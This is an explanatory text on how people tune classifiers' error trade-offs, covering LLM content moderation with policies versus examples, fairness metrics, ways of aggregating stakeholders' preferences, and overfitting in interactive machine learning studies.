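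*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared giving models a written policy with giving them examples, using posts from the social network Bluesky. In one condition, the models received Bluesky's full policy of about 3,000 words. In another, they received label definitions and ten typical examples of each kind of violation, taken from Bluesky's past decisions, along with ten safe posts. The table gives results for 1,000 randomly chosen posts. The researchers judged 2.7% of these posts unsafe.

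| Model | Precision, policy | Recall, policy | F1, policy | Precision, examples | Recall, examples | F1, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

Policies and examples produced similar F1 scores. With examples, GPT-5.6 and Gemma 4 caught far more unsafe posts, but a smaller share of their flags were correct. Gemini 3.5 hardly changed. The sample had about 27 unsafe posts, so Gemma 4's recall gain is only six or seven posts, and its exact size is uncertain. Examples also made Gemma 4 more than six times slower because it had to process extra images with every post.

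When given only short definitions of each violation, the models flagged far more posts than the researchers did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions cut the flagging rate roughly in half. Some of the policy text may have had no effect. When asked to justify its decisions on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, Gemma 4 cited only half of the policy's 177 rules, so editing one of the others might make no difference.

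Safety training did not guarantee that a model would follow the policy well. Llama Guard, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, did worse than its general-purpose base model even when given Bluesky's policy. Shieldstral, whose developers trained it to accept different policies, flagged 34% of the random posts.

### What "be stricter" means to a model

Under the rule for two classes, a threshold on calibrated probabilities determines how many more good comments the classifier wrongly flags for each extra unwanted comment it catches. This ratio is about one when the threshold is lowered slightly from 0.5, and about three when it is lowered slightly from 0.25. The instruction "be stricter" doesn't set the ratio. It could be a half or ten, and the person who writes the instruction can't tell which from the wording.

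When a policy changes, language models do tend to change their verdicts in the right direction. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested models that judge whether an AI agent's recorded actions were safe, a task similar to content filtering. They replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks. Across five models and 200 cases each, 516 verdicts changed, all but one from "unsafe" to "safe". But the share that changed varied widely between models, with 32% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The test deliberately included many ambiguous cases, so fewer verdicts would probably change in ordinary use.

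Edits that weren't meant to affect verdicts also changed some of them. Moving a policy's exceptions to the front changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the normal variation between runs. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers changed between 2.5% and 10.5%, mostly toward "unsafe". The largest model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no excess changes after rewordings that kept the meaning, so this problem may shrink as models improve. A better model wouldn't solve the problem of the unknown exchange rate, though, because "stricter" doesn't specify an amount.

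*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared a basic prompt with two that contained additional in-context material. It reported the number of errors and the share that were lenient, meaning that the model accepted something it should have rejected. Multiplying the number of errors by that share gives the counts of lenient errors below, which are a rough guide to how much harm a change of prompt can do.

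| Prompt | Accuracy | Lenient errors | Strict errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 96.6% | 330 | 76 |
| Short addition | 96.8% | 283 | 103 |
| Long addition | 96.0% | 249 | 226 |

The short addition removed 47 lenient errors and added 27 strict ones, or about 0.6 strict errors for each lenient error removed. Going from the short addition to the long one removed another 34 lenient errors and added 123 strict ones, or about 3.6 for each one removed. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point throughout, so someone who tracked only accuracy would have missed most of this shift from lenient to strict errors.

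### Measuring the effect on labeled cases

The only way to measure how a prompt trades one kind of error for another is to test it on cases whose correct labels are known. Suppose someone labels 200 comments, 50 of them unwanted. Their current prompt catches 30 of the unwanted comments and removes 10 good ones. After they add "be stricter", it catches 38 and removes 34 good ones. The new prompt therefore removes three more good comments for each extra unwanted comment it catches. The change is worthwhile only if this person thinks missing an unwanted comment is more than three times as bad as removing a good one.

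The comments used to test a prompt should be ones the person didn't use to write it. Running the same prompt twice is also useful, because some verdicts change by chance. In tests by Weng and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts differed between runs in 6.8% of comparisons, even at the setting meant to minimize randomness. Rare content requires many more labels. At the rate found on Bluesky, someone would have to label about 1,900 random posts to find 50 unsafe ones.

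The measurement applies only to the model that produced it. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) gave the same instructions to several small, older models and found opposite errors. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless content and missed 8% of harmful content, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. Rewording the instructions usually didn't change which kind of error a model leaned toward, but swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed the lean in 4 of 12 tests.

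Hu compares models by their expected cost,

(1 − π)·FA + πλ·Miss,

where π is the share of content that is harmful, FA is the share of harmless content flagged, Miss is the share of harmful content missed, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If 5% of content is harmful and both errors are equally bad, OLMo-2-7B has a cost of 0.12 and the larger Qwen2.5-32B has 0.18. If a miss is ten times as bad, the costs are 0.36 and 0.22, and Qwen is the better choice. The same formula works for comparing two versions of a prompt.

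### Putting a slider back on a language model

A builder can recover a threshold from some language models by reading the probability the model assigns to the answer "flag". These probabilities are usually too extreme. Hu corrected them with temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant fitted to labeled cases. For Llama-3.1-8B the constant was 9, which turns a probability of 99.9% into about 68%. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 across the models. But half of the test content was harmful, so a builder would need to fit the constant again for an ordinary feed. Some companies hide the probabilities, as OpenAI does for GPT-5.4-mini.

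Even a well-calibrated probability may be the wrong scale for a threshold slider. A model can give a mild insult a high probability of breaking a strict policy, although the harm is small. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a model to score severity from 0 to 100. A strict platform removes everything that scores 20 or more, a moderate one 40 or more, and a loose one 60 or more.

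They tested this on messages to chatbots, which people had sorted into five severity levels. FlexGuard averaged an F1 of 80.3% across the three policies with these preset thresholds and 81.8% with thresholds chosen on labeled cases. GPT-5 averaged 73.3% with written instructions for each policy. Qwen3Guard, a yes-or-no classifier whose threshold the researchers adjusted for each policy, fell from 83.0% under the strict policy to 67.1% under the loose one.

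Part of that fall comes from the metric. Half of the messages count as unsafe under the strict policy and a quarter under the loose one. A classifier that always catches 80% of unsafe messages and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones would see its F1 drop from 84% to 76% without getting worse. Qwen3Guard's F1 fell by twice as much, so the severity score probably helps. But the score reflects the researchers' idea of what is severe. A user who doesn't mind swearing but hates sexual comments would still need a separate threshold for each, or a way to explain the difference in words.

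## What happens when people disagree about the right trade-off?

Someone can tune their own comment filter without affecting anyone else's. But a bank usually has one classifier for all its applicants, and a court has one for all its defendants, so people who want different balances of errors have to share a result. *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility* (Zhang, Bellamy and Varshney, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that advises on bail. A defendant wants to avoid wrongful detention, and a judge wants to avoid releasing someone who will commit another crime. The public may also care whether the errors fall more heavily on one group. Metric elicitation could find a different metric for each of them, but the court would still need a single rule.

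### Equal selection rates and equal true-positive rates

Group fairness measures compare a classifier's results for different groups, such as men and women. Two common ones are:

- **Equal selection rates**, also called demographic parity: the classifier answers "yes" for the same share of each group.
- **Equal true-positive rates**, also called equal opportunity: among the people who should get a "yes", the same share of each group gets one. In other words, recall is the same for each group.

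Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 60 in group A and 40 in group B would repay it. If the bank uses one threshold for everyone, it approves 60 people in group A, of whom 48 repay, and 32 in group B, of whom 24 repay. The table shows what happens if the bank lowers the threshold for group B only.

| Threshold for group B | Approved, A | Approved, B | True-positive rate, A | True-positive rate, B | Accuracy |
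|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as for A | 60 | 32 (24 repay) | 80% | 60% | 76% |
| Lower | 60 | 50 (32 repay) | 80% | 80% | 75% |
| Lower still | 60 | 60 (35 repay) | 80% | 87.5% | 73% |

Equalizing selection rates lowers accuracy by three percentage points here, because the bank approves 28 more people in group B and only 11 of them repay. It also raises group B's true-positive rate above group A's. Approving everyone would make both rates equal across the groups, but half of the decisions would be wrong.

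Disparate impact is the selection rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the other group. Under a US employment guideline, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of discrimination. In the table, the ratio rises from 0.53 in the first row to 0.83 in the second and 1 in the third. Someone who accepts the guideline could choose the second row, while someone who wants equal selection rates would choose the third.

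### Weighing fairness against profit

Zhang and colleagues designed a way for a policy maker to choose between such options. They used the German loan data whose cost matrix Elkan corrected, and set a separate threshold for applicants aged 25 or under. They assumed the bank earns $2,000 on a repaid loan and loses $10,000 on a default.

The policy maker compares profit, equal selection rates and similar error rates in pairs, rating which goal matters more and by how much on a scale from 1 to 9. The program arranges the ratings in a matrix and takes its main eigenvector as the weights. For example, someone who rates profit and equal selection rates as equally important, and each as twice as important as similar error rates, gets weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If the ratings contradict each other too much, the program prompts for new ones. It then searches for the best pair of thresholds, rejecting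 any pair that gives one group a selection rate below 80% of the other's.

| Main priority | Profit per applicant | Gap in selection rates | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | $130 | −0.06 | 0.11 |
| Equal selection rates | $40 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Similar error rates | −$250 | −0.08 | 0 |
| Weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 | $110 | −0.01 | 0.14 |

Negative gaps in selection rates mean that younger applicants got loans less often. In the last row, giving up $20 of profit per applicant almost closes that gap, but the test set had only 200 applicants, about 38 of them young. A change of five percentage points is therefore about two young people, and the lost profit is about what the bank earns from two repaid loans. The researchers chose all the ratings themselves and left a study with users to future work.

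### What 837 people preferred

People may also disagree about whether fairness between groups should count at all. For *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, Yokota and Nakao recruited people in the US through a website for paid online tasks and had 837 participants after removing careless and incomplete responses. Each participant chose the better of two imaginary job-matching classifiers 20 times. A table listed ten applicants with their race (Black or White), their expertise (high or low), whether an employer had hired them, and what each classifier predicted. The two classifiers' predictions differed for two applicants and were correct for the other eight.

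The researchers described each classifier by seven metrics: accuracy, precision, recall, specificity (the share of true "no" cases that the classifier rejects), disparate impact, the ratio of the groups' true-positive rates, and "counterfactual fairness". They measured the last as the share of applicants who both had high expertise and received a "yes", although the term usually means that changing only a person's race, for example, would not change the answer.

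For each participant, the researchers found the seven weights that made that person's choices most probable. They then used an algorithm to divide the participants into five clusters, each containing people with similar weights.

| Cluster | People | Higher weight on | Lower weight on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 377 | specificity | precision |
| B | 368 | precision | specificity |
| C | 41 | equal true-positive rates, expertise | disparate impact |
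| D | 29 | nothing clearly | equal true-positive rates, expertise, accuracy, specificity, recall |
| E | 22 | disparate impact, specificity | equal true-positive rates, recall |

Clusters A and B contain 89% of the participants, and on average these people gave the fairness metrics no special weight. The other 92 people had stronger views on fairness but disagreed about which measure mattered. People with more than five years of programming experience made up 56% of cluster C, compared with 35% of all participants. Neither gender nor political affiliation was clearly associated with any cluster.

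The opposition between A and B is puzzling, because wrongly predicting that someone will be hired lowers both precision and specificity. Some of the contrast may come from the estimation, since 20 choices are few for estimating seven weights, especially when the metrics overlap. The way the researchers made the questions also means that, on average, one classifier was right about all ten applicants in half of the questions, so people had to choose between different mistakes only in the other half.

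The apparent indifference to fairness should be interpreted with similar caution. The screen showed no fairness scores, so participants could notice a difference between Black and White applicants only by reading the rows. A weight near zero could mean that someone didn't care about the difference or that they didn't see it.

### When lay people's feedback changes the model

Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, applied people's feedback to a working loan classifier. The classifier approved foreigners at 0.718 times the rate of citizens, compared with 0.854 in its training data. In an online study, 388 people spent 20 minutes looking through 300 of its decisions. They could mark each decision as fair or unfair and change how much each attribute, such as income or nationality, counted towards it.

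Of these participants, 230 changed some weights. When the researchers averaged the suggested weights for each application, the ratio rose to 0.814, just above the guideline. They also applied each person's changes separately. Exactly half of the 230 people raised the ratio, to an average of 0.91, and the other half lowered it, to an average of 0.63. Averaging everyone's weights raised the ratio partly because the gains were larger than the losses.

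It isn't clear that participants were trying to help foreigners. Those who raised the ratio and those who lowered it did not differ significantly in the weight they gave to nationality, but they did differ on attributes such as credit risk and loan type. About 58% of the decisions participants marked as unfair were approvals of citizens, and only 14% were rejections of foreigners. Many participants judged fairness by whether the applicant could afford the loan, which disparate impact doesn't measure.

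*Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (Taka, Nakao and colleagues, 2023) reports two more loan studies, with a more complex classifier and public data. When a participant marked a decision as unfair, the researchers reversed it and added the case to the training data. In the first study, 58 people gave feedback without seeing its effect. In the second, 66 people saw accuracy and two fairness measures change after each piece of feedback, and could undo their most recent feedback. The table shows the results of retraining one model on everyone's feedback. Each ratio is the lowest selection rate of any group divided by the highest, so 1 means equal rates.

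| | Accuracy | Ratio, gender | Ratio, marital status | Ratio, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, before | 66.6% | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| After "unfair" labels | 65.0% | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Second study, before | 69.9% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| After "unfair" labels | 69.2% | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| After labels and weight changes | 68.0% | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.53 |

In the first study, feedback improved all three ratios slightly but lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. In the second, it made selection rates less equal for gender and age. When the researchers also used participants' weight changes, every ratio got worse and accuracy fell by 1.9 points. The gender ratio stayed above 0.8 only in the version that used labels alone, so Taka and colleagues' claim that the model was still fair on gender by that threshold applies only to that version.

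The two studies used different training sets and showed people different applications, so these figures don't show that seeing the effects made people's feedback worse. Participants in the second study also disagreed about what fairness means. When asked how to judge fairness, 31 of the 66 said people should be treated the same whether or not they belong to a legally protected group, and 25 said protected groups should not be disproportionately disadvantaged. The first view is closer to counterfactual fairness, which the researchers measured by changing only an applicant's gender, age or marital status and checking whether the prediction stayed the same. Feedback changed this measure by less than 2% in either direction.

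### Averaging

When a builder averages people's preferences, the result depends on which number the builder averages. Suppose one person thinks a false positive is 9 times as bad as a false negative, and another thinks the reverse. Their best thresholds are 0.9 and 0.1. The average of their ratios, 9 and 1/9, is about 4.6, which gives a threshold of 0.82. If the builder inverts the ratios before averaging, the threshold is 0.18. A fairer method is to scale each person's weights for the two errors so that they add up to 1, then average those. This gives a threshold of 0.5, which neither person asked for.

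Yokota and Nakao object that averaging can leave minorities with little influence. If 89 people out of 100 give fairness no weight and the other 11 give it half of their total weight, the average weight is only 5.5%. A builder can address this by averaging within each group first, or by setting a minimum that no average can override, as Zhang, Bellamy and Varshney did with their 80% rule. But someone still has to decide which groups count and where to set the minimum.

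Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If three people want thresholds of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the average is 0.6. The third person can move it to about 0.7 by claiming to want 0.99.

### Voting

A majority vote removes this incentive when people are choosing only one threshold. With a linear metric, each person's preference has a single peak, so the middle person's choice beats every alternative. In the example, the first two people would vote for 0.6 over anything higher, and the last two would vote for it over anything lower, so the third person gains nothing by claiming 0.99.

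The objection to voting is that it ignores how much people care. A small majority with a mild preference can outvote a large minority that would suffer badly. Letting voters rank several options, with points for second and third choices, captures a little more, but a ranking still doesn't show how strongly a voter prefers one option to the next.

When people choose between fairness measures, which have no natural order, the result can also depend on how the options are grouped. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) used a loan classifier to explain eight measures to 18 people without a background in AI, then asked for their top three. Nobody put equal selection rates first. Seven people preferred a version that compares groups only among applicants who are alike in a relevant way, such as their type of job. Six chose counterfactual fairness, and five chose consistency, which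 means that similar people get similar answers. Two of these people ranked counterfactual fairness and consistency equally.

A vote on single measures would therefore choose the comparison among similar applicants. But a vote on categories of measures would choose individual fairness, because nine people put a measure of fairness to individuals first, while seven favored subgroups, such as young women, and two favored single groups. When Luo and colleagues gave 3, 2 and 1 points to each person's first, second and third choices, the comparison among similar applicants won with 36 points, followed by consistency with 23 and counterfactual fairness with 21. The researchers still worried that such a formula is a technical answer to a social problem.

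Nakao co-wrote this study and the job-matching and loan-feedback studies, so much of the evidence on how lay people judge a classifier's fairness comes from one research group.

### Negotiation

Luo and colleagues then put people with different preferences into three teams and asked each team to agree unanimously. One person didn't attend. The first team eliminated the less popular measures by majority vote, then split three to three. After discussing their reasons, they agreed to compare groups of similar applicants first, and to use counterfactual fairness if someone complained about a decision.

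In the second team, everyone explained their preferences, but nobody changed their mind. A vote failed too, because they would accept only a unanimous result, so they settled on a similar combination. In the third team, two people did most of the arguing. That team also combined the two kinds of measure, but put counterfactual fairness first.

Discussion can favor confident speakers and harden people's positions, and it is difficult to organize for thousands of people. Luo and colleagues suggest using tools that show everyone's preferences and reasons, possibly anonymously, and having representatives for larger groups. A harder problem is that the teams could agree by including everyone's favorite measure, without deciding how much accuracy to give up or what to do if improving one measure made another worse.

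A tool called Orbit brings such conflicts into the discussion. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) built it for systems that rank products in an online shop, and spent five months with a 50-person team working on them. Product managers could point to bad search results but often couldn't say what should change in the model, and turning their complaints into changes typically took weeks of discussion.

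Orbit shows the weight of each goal in a ranking system. In the researchers' example, a product manager complains that a search for "30 quart coolers" returns coolers of other sizes. The manager sees that exact matches have a weight of only 0.2, compared with 3 for clicks. An engineer raises the weight for exact matches to 1.5 and sees the old and new rankings side by side. The results for this search improve, but the overall scores for purchases and highly rated products fall. The engineer finds that the harm comes mainly from broad searches, so they apply the higher weight only to searches that mention a quantity.

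Averaging the old and new weights would have applied a weight of 0.85 to every search and missed this solution. Looking at the consequences together can show people that they disagree about fewer cases than they thought.

In a test, 12 practitioners explored an average of 10.8 trade-offs with Orbit and 3.8 with their usual programming notebooks in the same time. With Orbit, 91% said they could easily understand the trade-offs, compared with 50% for notebooks. However, each person worked alone and responded to complaints from imaginary colleagues, so the test doesn't show whether Orbit helps people agree.

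### A model for each person

Giving each user their own model avoids the need to compromise. In their second study, Taka and colleagues also trained a separate model on each participant's feedback. In these personal models, the gap in error rates between age groups shrank by 5% to 7% on average, depending on the type of feedback. In the model trained on everyone's feedback, it grew by 13% to 24%. The comparison is imperfect because each personal model was trained on much less feedback, but it suggests that pooling feedback can move a model in a direction that most contributors' own feedback did not.

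A bank can't let applicants choose the model that evaluates them, because they would choose one that approves them. If each loan officer had a personal model instead, two identical applicants could get different decisions. Personal models make more sense for something like a comment filter, where the user bears most of the consequences of errors, although people whose good comments are hidden still have no say in the choice of model.

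Separate models can also be a step towards a shared one. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) calculated which model each stakeholder group would choose on its own if it could give up at most five percentage points of accuracy for its preferred kind of fairness. The model for public safety advocates was 94.25% accurate, and the one for civil rights organizations was 96.1%. Comparing such models would show the groups how much they disagree before they negotiate.

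### Those who tune and those who bear the errors

All of these methods can leave out the people whom the classifier's errors would harm most. Every participant in the job-matching study had a job, 53% were employers, and almost 95% had built a machine learning model. An unemployed person whom the classifier wrongly rejects might weigh the errors very differently. In Zhang, Bellamy and Varshney's loan example, wrongly refusing someone costs the bank $2,000 in lost profit, but the calculation leaves out the harm to the applicant.

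One remedy is to keep the two sides' interests separate. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) uses one utility for the decision-maker and another for fairness. Both are based on the consequences of decisions, not just on the classifier's predictions. It then works out the Pareto front between them, so everyone involved can see the possible trade-offs before anyone chooses a policy.

Another option is to let the people affected do some of the tuning. Nakao and colleagues acknowledge the objections that these people may lack technical knowledge or have their own biases, and that fairness may be a right that should apply to everyone in the same way. They reply that leaving out the people affected gives experts all the control, and that those people can contribute without having the final say.

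More recent studies suggest that lay people can do more than pick a measure from a list. In *I think this is fair* (2025), 26 people chose different measures for different features, and some changed their priorities as they learned more. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), 18 people turned their own ideas of fairness into working criteria by using existing metrics, combining them or inventing new ones. Both studies used a credit-rating scenario, so the participants' choices did not affect their own loans.

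## Does human tuning improve a classifier on new data, and can people tell?

People tune a classifier on a limited set of cases, but they want it to work on new ones. Suppose a classifier gets 6 of 100 cases wrong. If the 100 cases are a random sample of what it will face later, its true error rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 12% (a 95% confidence interval). With 60 errors in 1,000 cases, the range is about 5% to 8%. The uncertainty is usually greater for a rare class, which is often the one people care about most. If only 30 of the cases are cancers and the classifier finds 27 of them, its true recall could plausibly be between about 74% and 97%.

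A click in ManiMatrix moves one case, which is small compared with this uncertainty. Comparing two versions of a classifier on the same cases is more precise, because only the cases on which they differ matter. But a small adjustment changes few answers. If it doesn't really change the error rate, each changed answer is as likely to become wrong as right, like a coin toss. Five corrections with no new mistakes are therefore weak evidence, since five tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time. Six tosses do so about 3% of the time, so an adjustment has to correct at least six cases without a new mistake to pass the usual 5% test.

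Someone who only moves a threshold can be sure of the direction of its effect, because raising it never adds false positives. They can be less sure how many false positives they remove for each false negative they add. If the last change removed two false positives and added one false negative in the data shown on the screen, the true ratio for new cases could easily be one to one or four to one.

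### Why leave-one-out results stop protecting

ManiMatrix shows leave-one-out results so that a model can't score well just by memorizing its training data. But a person can still overfit to these results by trying many settings and keeping the one that looks best.

Suppose someone tries 20 settings on 100 cases, and every setting has a true error rate of 10%. Each setting would make about 10 errors, give or take a few. If the errors were independent from one setting to the next, the luckiest setting would make only about 5. The person would keep that setting and expect an error rate of 5%, but its error rate on new cases would be about 10%. Real settings tend to make many of the same mistakes, so this gap is smaller in practice. It still grows with the number of attempts, and participants in the ManiMatrix study averaged 88 operations per task.

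The standard remedy is to split the data into three parts. The program fits the model to the training set, the person watches the results on a development set (also called a validation set), and nobody looks at the test set until the tuning is over. Daee and colleagues count the development set as more training data once a user reacts to it, so it isn't enough on its own. The test set reveals overfitting, though it doesn't prevent it, as long as the person doesn't return to tuning after seeing the test result.

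### A hundred crowdworkers and 25 practitioners

In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) used a three-way data split to test whether people improve a classifier by editing its features. The classifier labeled film reviews as positive or negative, using words and short phrases as features.

To study how people make such decisions, they first asked 100 crowdworkers whether each of 56 words would help a program judge reviews. For each word, the screen showed ten snippets of text and two scores, one for a model with the word and one for a model without it. Participants thought the scores came from a real model, but the researchers had invented them so that the scores could conflict with what the word's meaning suggested. For "amazing", for example, the scores were 52 with the word and 94 without it.

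In a statistical model of participants' answers, the strength of a word's positive or negative meaning had about three times the weight of the score difference, with both factors on comparable scales. Participants also took longer to answer when a word's meaning and the scores conflicted.

The second study used a real classifier and 25 people who had taken a machine learning course or built models. The classifier was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and started with about 6,460 words and phrases. For each participant, the program trained the classifier on 400 reviews and calculated scores on a development set of 100. For each of the 56 most informative words, participants saw the F1 with and without the word and chose whether to keep it. The program retrained the classifier before showing the next word. The final result came from a test set of 2,500 reviews that participants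 never saw.

| Average F1 | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Development set (100 reviews) | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| Test set (2,500 reviews) | 0.774 | 0.763 |

On the development set, the improvement amounted to roughly four reviews. On the test set, F1 fell by 0.011, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.230). However, the published figures are not quite consistent. With 25 people and the standard deviation of 0.019 that Wu and colleagues report, a 95% interval would run from about −0.019 to −0.003, but they say theirs includes zero. So on average the edits didn't help and may have done slight harm.

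Some participants finished with a better model on the test set. Wu and colleagues looked for something that set these participants apart, such as the number of words they removed, but found nothing. Even in the successful sessions, test F1 went up and down from one edit to the next. They concluded that the differences between participants were largely random.

Wu and colleagues attribute the gap between the two sets to overfitting. This is plausible, but participants seem to have paid little attention to the scores. They removed 28.3 words on average, and the scores favored removing 25.8, but only about 14.2 words were in both groups. Removing 28 words at random would have matched about 13. Participants also rated the importance of the scores at 1.96 out of 5, compared with 4.24 for the meaning of the word. People who mostly ignored the scores had limited opportunity to overfit to them, so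 part of the rise on the development set may have another cause.

Participants may have been right to ignore the scores. Removing a single word changed the development F1 by 0.04 to 0.05 on average, about as much as the total gain over a whole session. One word out of 6,460 should rarely matter that much. Training a random forest involves chance, and 100 reviews is a small sample, so much of the change they saw was probably noise.

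### Simulating the edits

Because a person tires after 56 words, Wu and colleagues also wrote a program that made edits until it had rejected 1,000 possible changes in a row. It accepted or rejected each change based on the meaning of the words, the development score, or a mixture of the two that imitated the practitioners. It followed one of three strategies: deleting words, replacing words with longer phrases, or repairing the most badly misclassified documents first. They tested every pairing of decision rule and strategy with three collections of text, three sample sizes, three learning algorithms and four strengths of regularisation, repeating each combination 100 times, for a total of 97,200 runs.

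On average, none of the three ways of deciding and none of the three strategies changed test F1 significantly. The results did not support either of Wu and colleagues' predictions, that the mixed strategy would do better than the two it combines and that repairing individual documents would do worst.

The effect of the edits depended on how much data the program had. They improved the model slightly on average with 500 cases for training and development together, made no clear difference with 1,000, and made the model slightly worse with 5,000. In a typical run, F1 moved by only about 0.02 in either direction with 500 cases and about 0.01 with 5,000. Edits also helped models with extremely strong regularisation, but even the improved versions were worse than ordinary models.

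The average effect was slightly positive for film reviews, where the practitioners had made no progress, and negative for tweets and spam. With so many runs, even a very small average effect can be statistically significant, so these differences matter less than the overall lack of benefit.

Wu and colleagues note that they studied one kind of edit, on simple text classifiers, with participants who had no stake in the outcome. Someone working on their own problem might pay more attention to performance. Participants also couldn't see why the model made its mistakes, and the program carried out every decision exactly as given. The researchers explicitly do not claim that interactive machine learning fails.

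A person who only moves a classifier's threshold has much less opportunity to fit noise than one who edits its features. Moving a threshold over 100 cases can produce at most 101 different sets of answers, while choosing whether to keep or remove each of 56 words allows 2⁵⁶ different models, about 72 quadrillion. Someone who changes a full cost matrix or several hyperparameters is somewhere in between.

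As one remedy, Wu and colleagues suggest a "reusable holdout", which adds random noise to some answers to limit how much each one reveals about the development set, so that people can consult the set many times. This noise would probably hide the one-case changes that ManiMatrix users work with, so the two would be hard to combine. Wu and colleagues also suggest treating a person's edits as uncertain evidence rather than commands, which is close to what Daee and colleagues had already tried.

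### Correcting for feedback that echoes the data

When a program shows someone what it has learned and asks for their opinion, the answer partly repeats what they have just seen. If the program then treats the answer as independent evidence, it counts the same data twice. Daee and colleagues tested a correction for this on a program that predicted star ratings from reviews of kitchen products. This is regression, not classification, but the same double counting can happen with a classifier.

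The program learned from 500 reviews, using 824 words and phrases. Participants looked at 70 of these and moved a slider to show how likely each one was to be relevant to the rating. For 23 participants, every slider started at zero. For another 22, each slider started at the program's own estimate, and participants knew this. (The researchers excluded 3 of the 48 people who took part because they had skipped most questions or finished implausibly fast.)

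The correction assumes that people combine the program's estimate with their own knowledge by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability. If the program shows a probability *q* and the person answers *r*, the strength of the person's own evidence is

[*r* / (1 − *r*)] / [*q* / (1 − *q*)].

A result of 1 means the person added nothing. The program estimated a 0.89 probability that "best" was relevant, and participants answered 0.90 on average. The formula gives 9.0/8.1, or about 1.1, so they added almost nothing. For "good", the program estimated 0.26 and participants answered 0.71 on average, which gives about 7. The table shows what happens to the two estimates if the program treats each word separately.

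| Word | Program's estimate | Average answer | New estimate, answer counted as independent | New estimate, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| best | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| good | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.71 |

Without the correction, the program becomes almost certain about "best" because somebody agreed with its estimate. It also gives too little weight to the disagreement about "good", because the participants had already taken the low estimate into account when they answered 0.71, and the program then counts it again.

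Daee and colleagues measured the result by the average squared error on 4,649 other reviews.

| Participants | Before feedback | After feedback | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliders started at zero | 1.835 | 1.749 | – |
| Sliders started at the program's estimate | 1.835 | 1.744 | 1.705 |

Feedback reduced the error by about 5% in both groups, and the correction brought the total reduction to about 7%. It helped for all 22 participants. So the model improved despite the echo in people's answers, though the echo kept it from using some of what they knew.

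Seeing the program's estimates pulled people's answers toward them. For "heavy", one of the words on which the groups differed most, the program gave a probability of 0.20. People who saw this estimate answered 0.36 on average, while people who didn't see it answered 0.52, although their sliders had started even lower. Across all the words, the correlation between the estimates and the answers of people who saw them was 0.46, and the correction reduced it to about zero.

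Real people don't follow Bayes' theorem exactly. Daee and colleagues note that people may stay too close to the first number they see, and the formula would then underestimate how much they disagree. The test also had only one round of feedback, whereas someone tuning a classifier may react to dozens of results. Each reaction would depend on the earlier ones, which makes the person's own knowledge harder to separate out.

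### Studies in which people helped

In other studies, people clearly improved the model. In *Interactive machine learning*, people who drew decision trees by eye often produced good ones, even when they weren't experts in the subject. In an artificial example from the same paper, an "expert user" with domain knowledge built a much more accurate model than the automatic methods did. Because the researchers designed that example, it shows that such knowledge can matter, but not how often real experts have it.

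In *End-User Feature Labeling*, Das, Moore and colleagues (2013) asked 43 people with no background in machine learning to pick out words that would help a program sort messages into four topics: computers, things for sale, medicine and outer space. Participants saw 24 sorted messages, but no scores or predictions, and had twelve minutes to highlight anything they thought was typical of a topic.

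Participants marked an average of 32 features each. For all three methods that trained only on the 24 sorted messages, adding these features significantly improved classification of other messages. As a benchmark, Das and colleagues had a program choose ideal words by analyzing the whole collection. These gave better results than the participants' words, in some cases by about 10 percentage points of F1.

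Participants chose different features from the program. No participant picked "writes", the program's best word for medicine. They preferred words related in meaning to the topic, which were less informative on average. But about 40% of their features, such as phrases, combinations of words and punctuation, were new to the learning algorithm. The classifiers did slightly better with these than with only the algorithm's existing features.

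Das and colleagues also tested methods that learn from both sorted and unsorted messages. One of these methods did well with the ideal words, but with the participants' features it did worse than an ordinary classifier that ignored the features. A builder who tests tuning methods only with simulated users could therefore choose one that fails with real users.

The third study is by Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*. Their tool, EluciDebug, sorts messages about hockey and baseball, shows which words led to each decision, and lets users add words, remove them or change their weight. It uses naive Bayes and turns a user's change into extra imaginary occurrences of the word:

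probability of a word in a class = (real + imaginary occurrences of the word) / (real + imaginary occurrences of all words).

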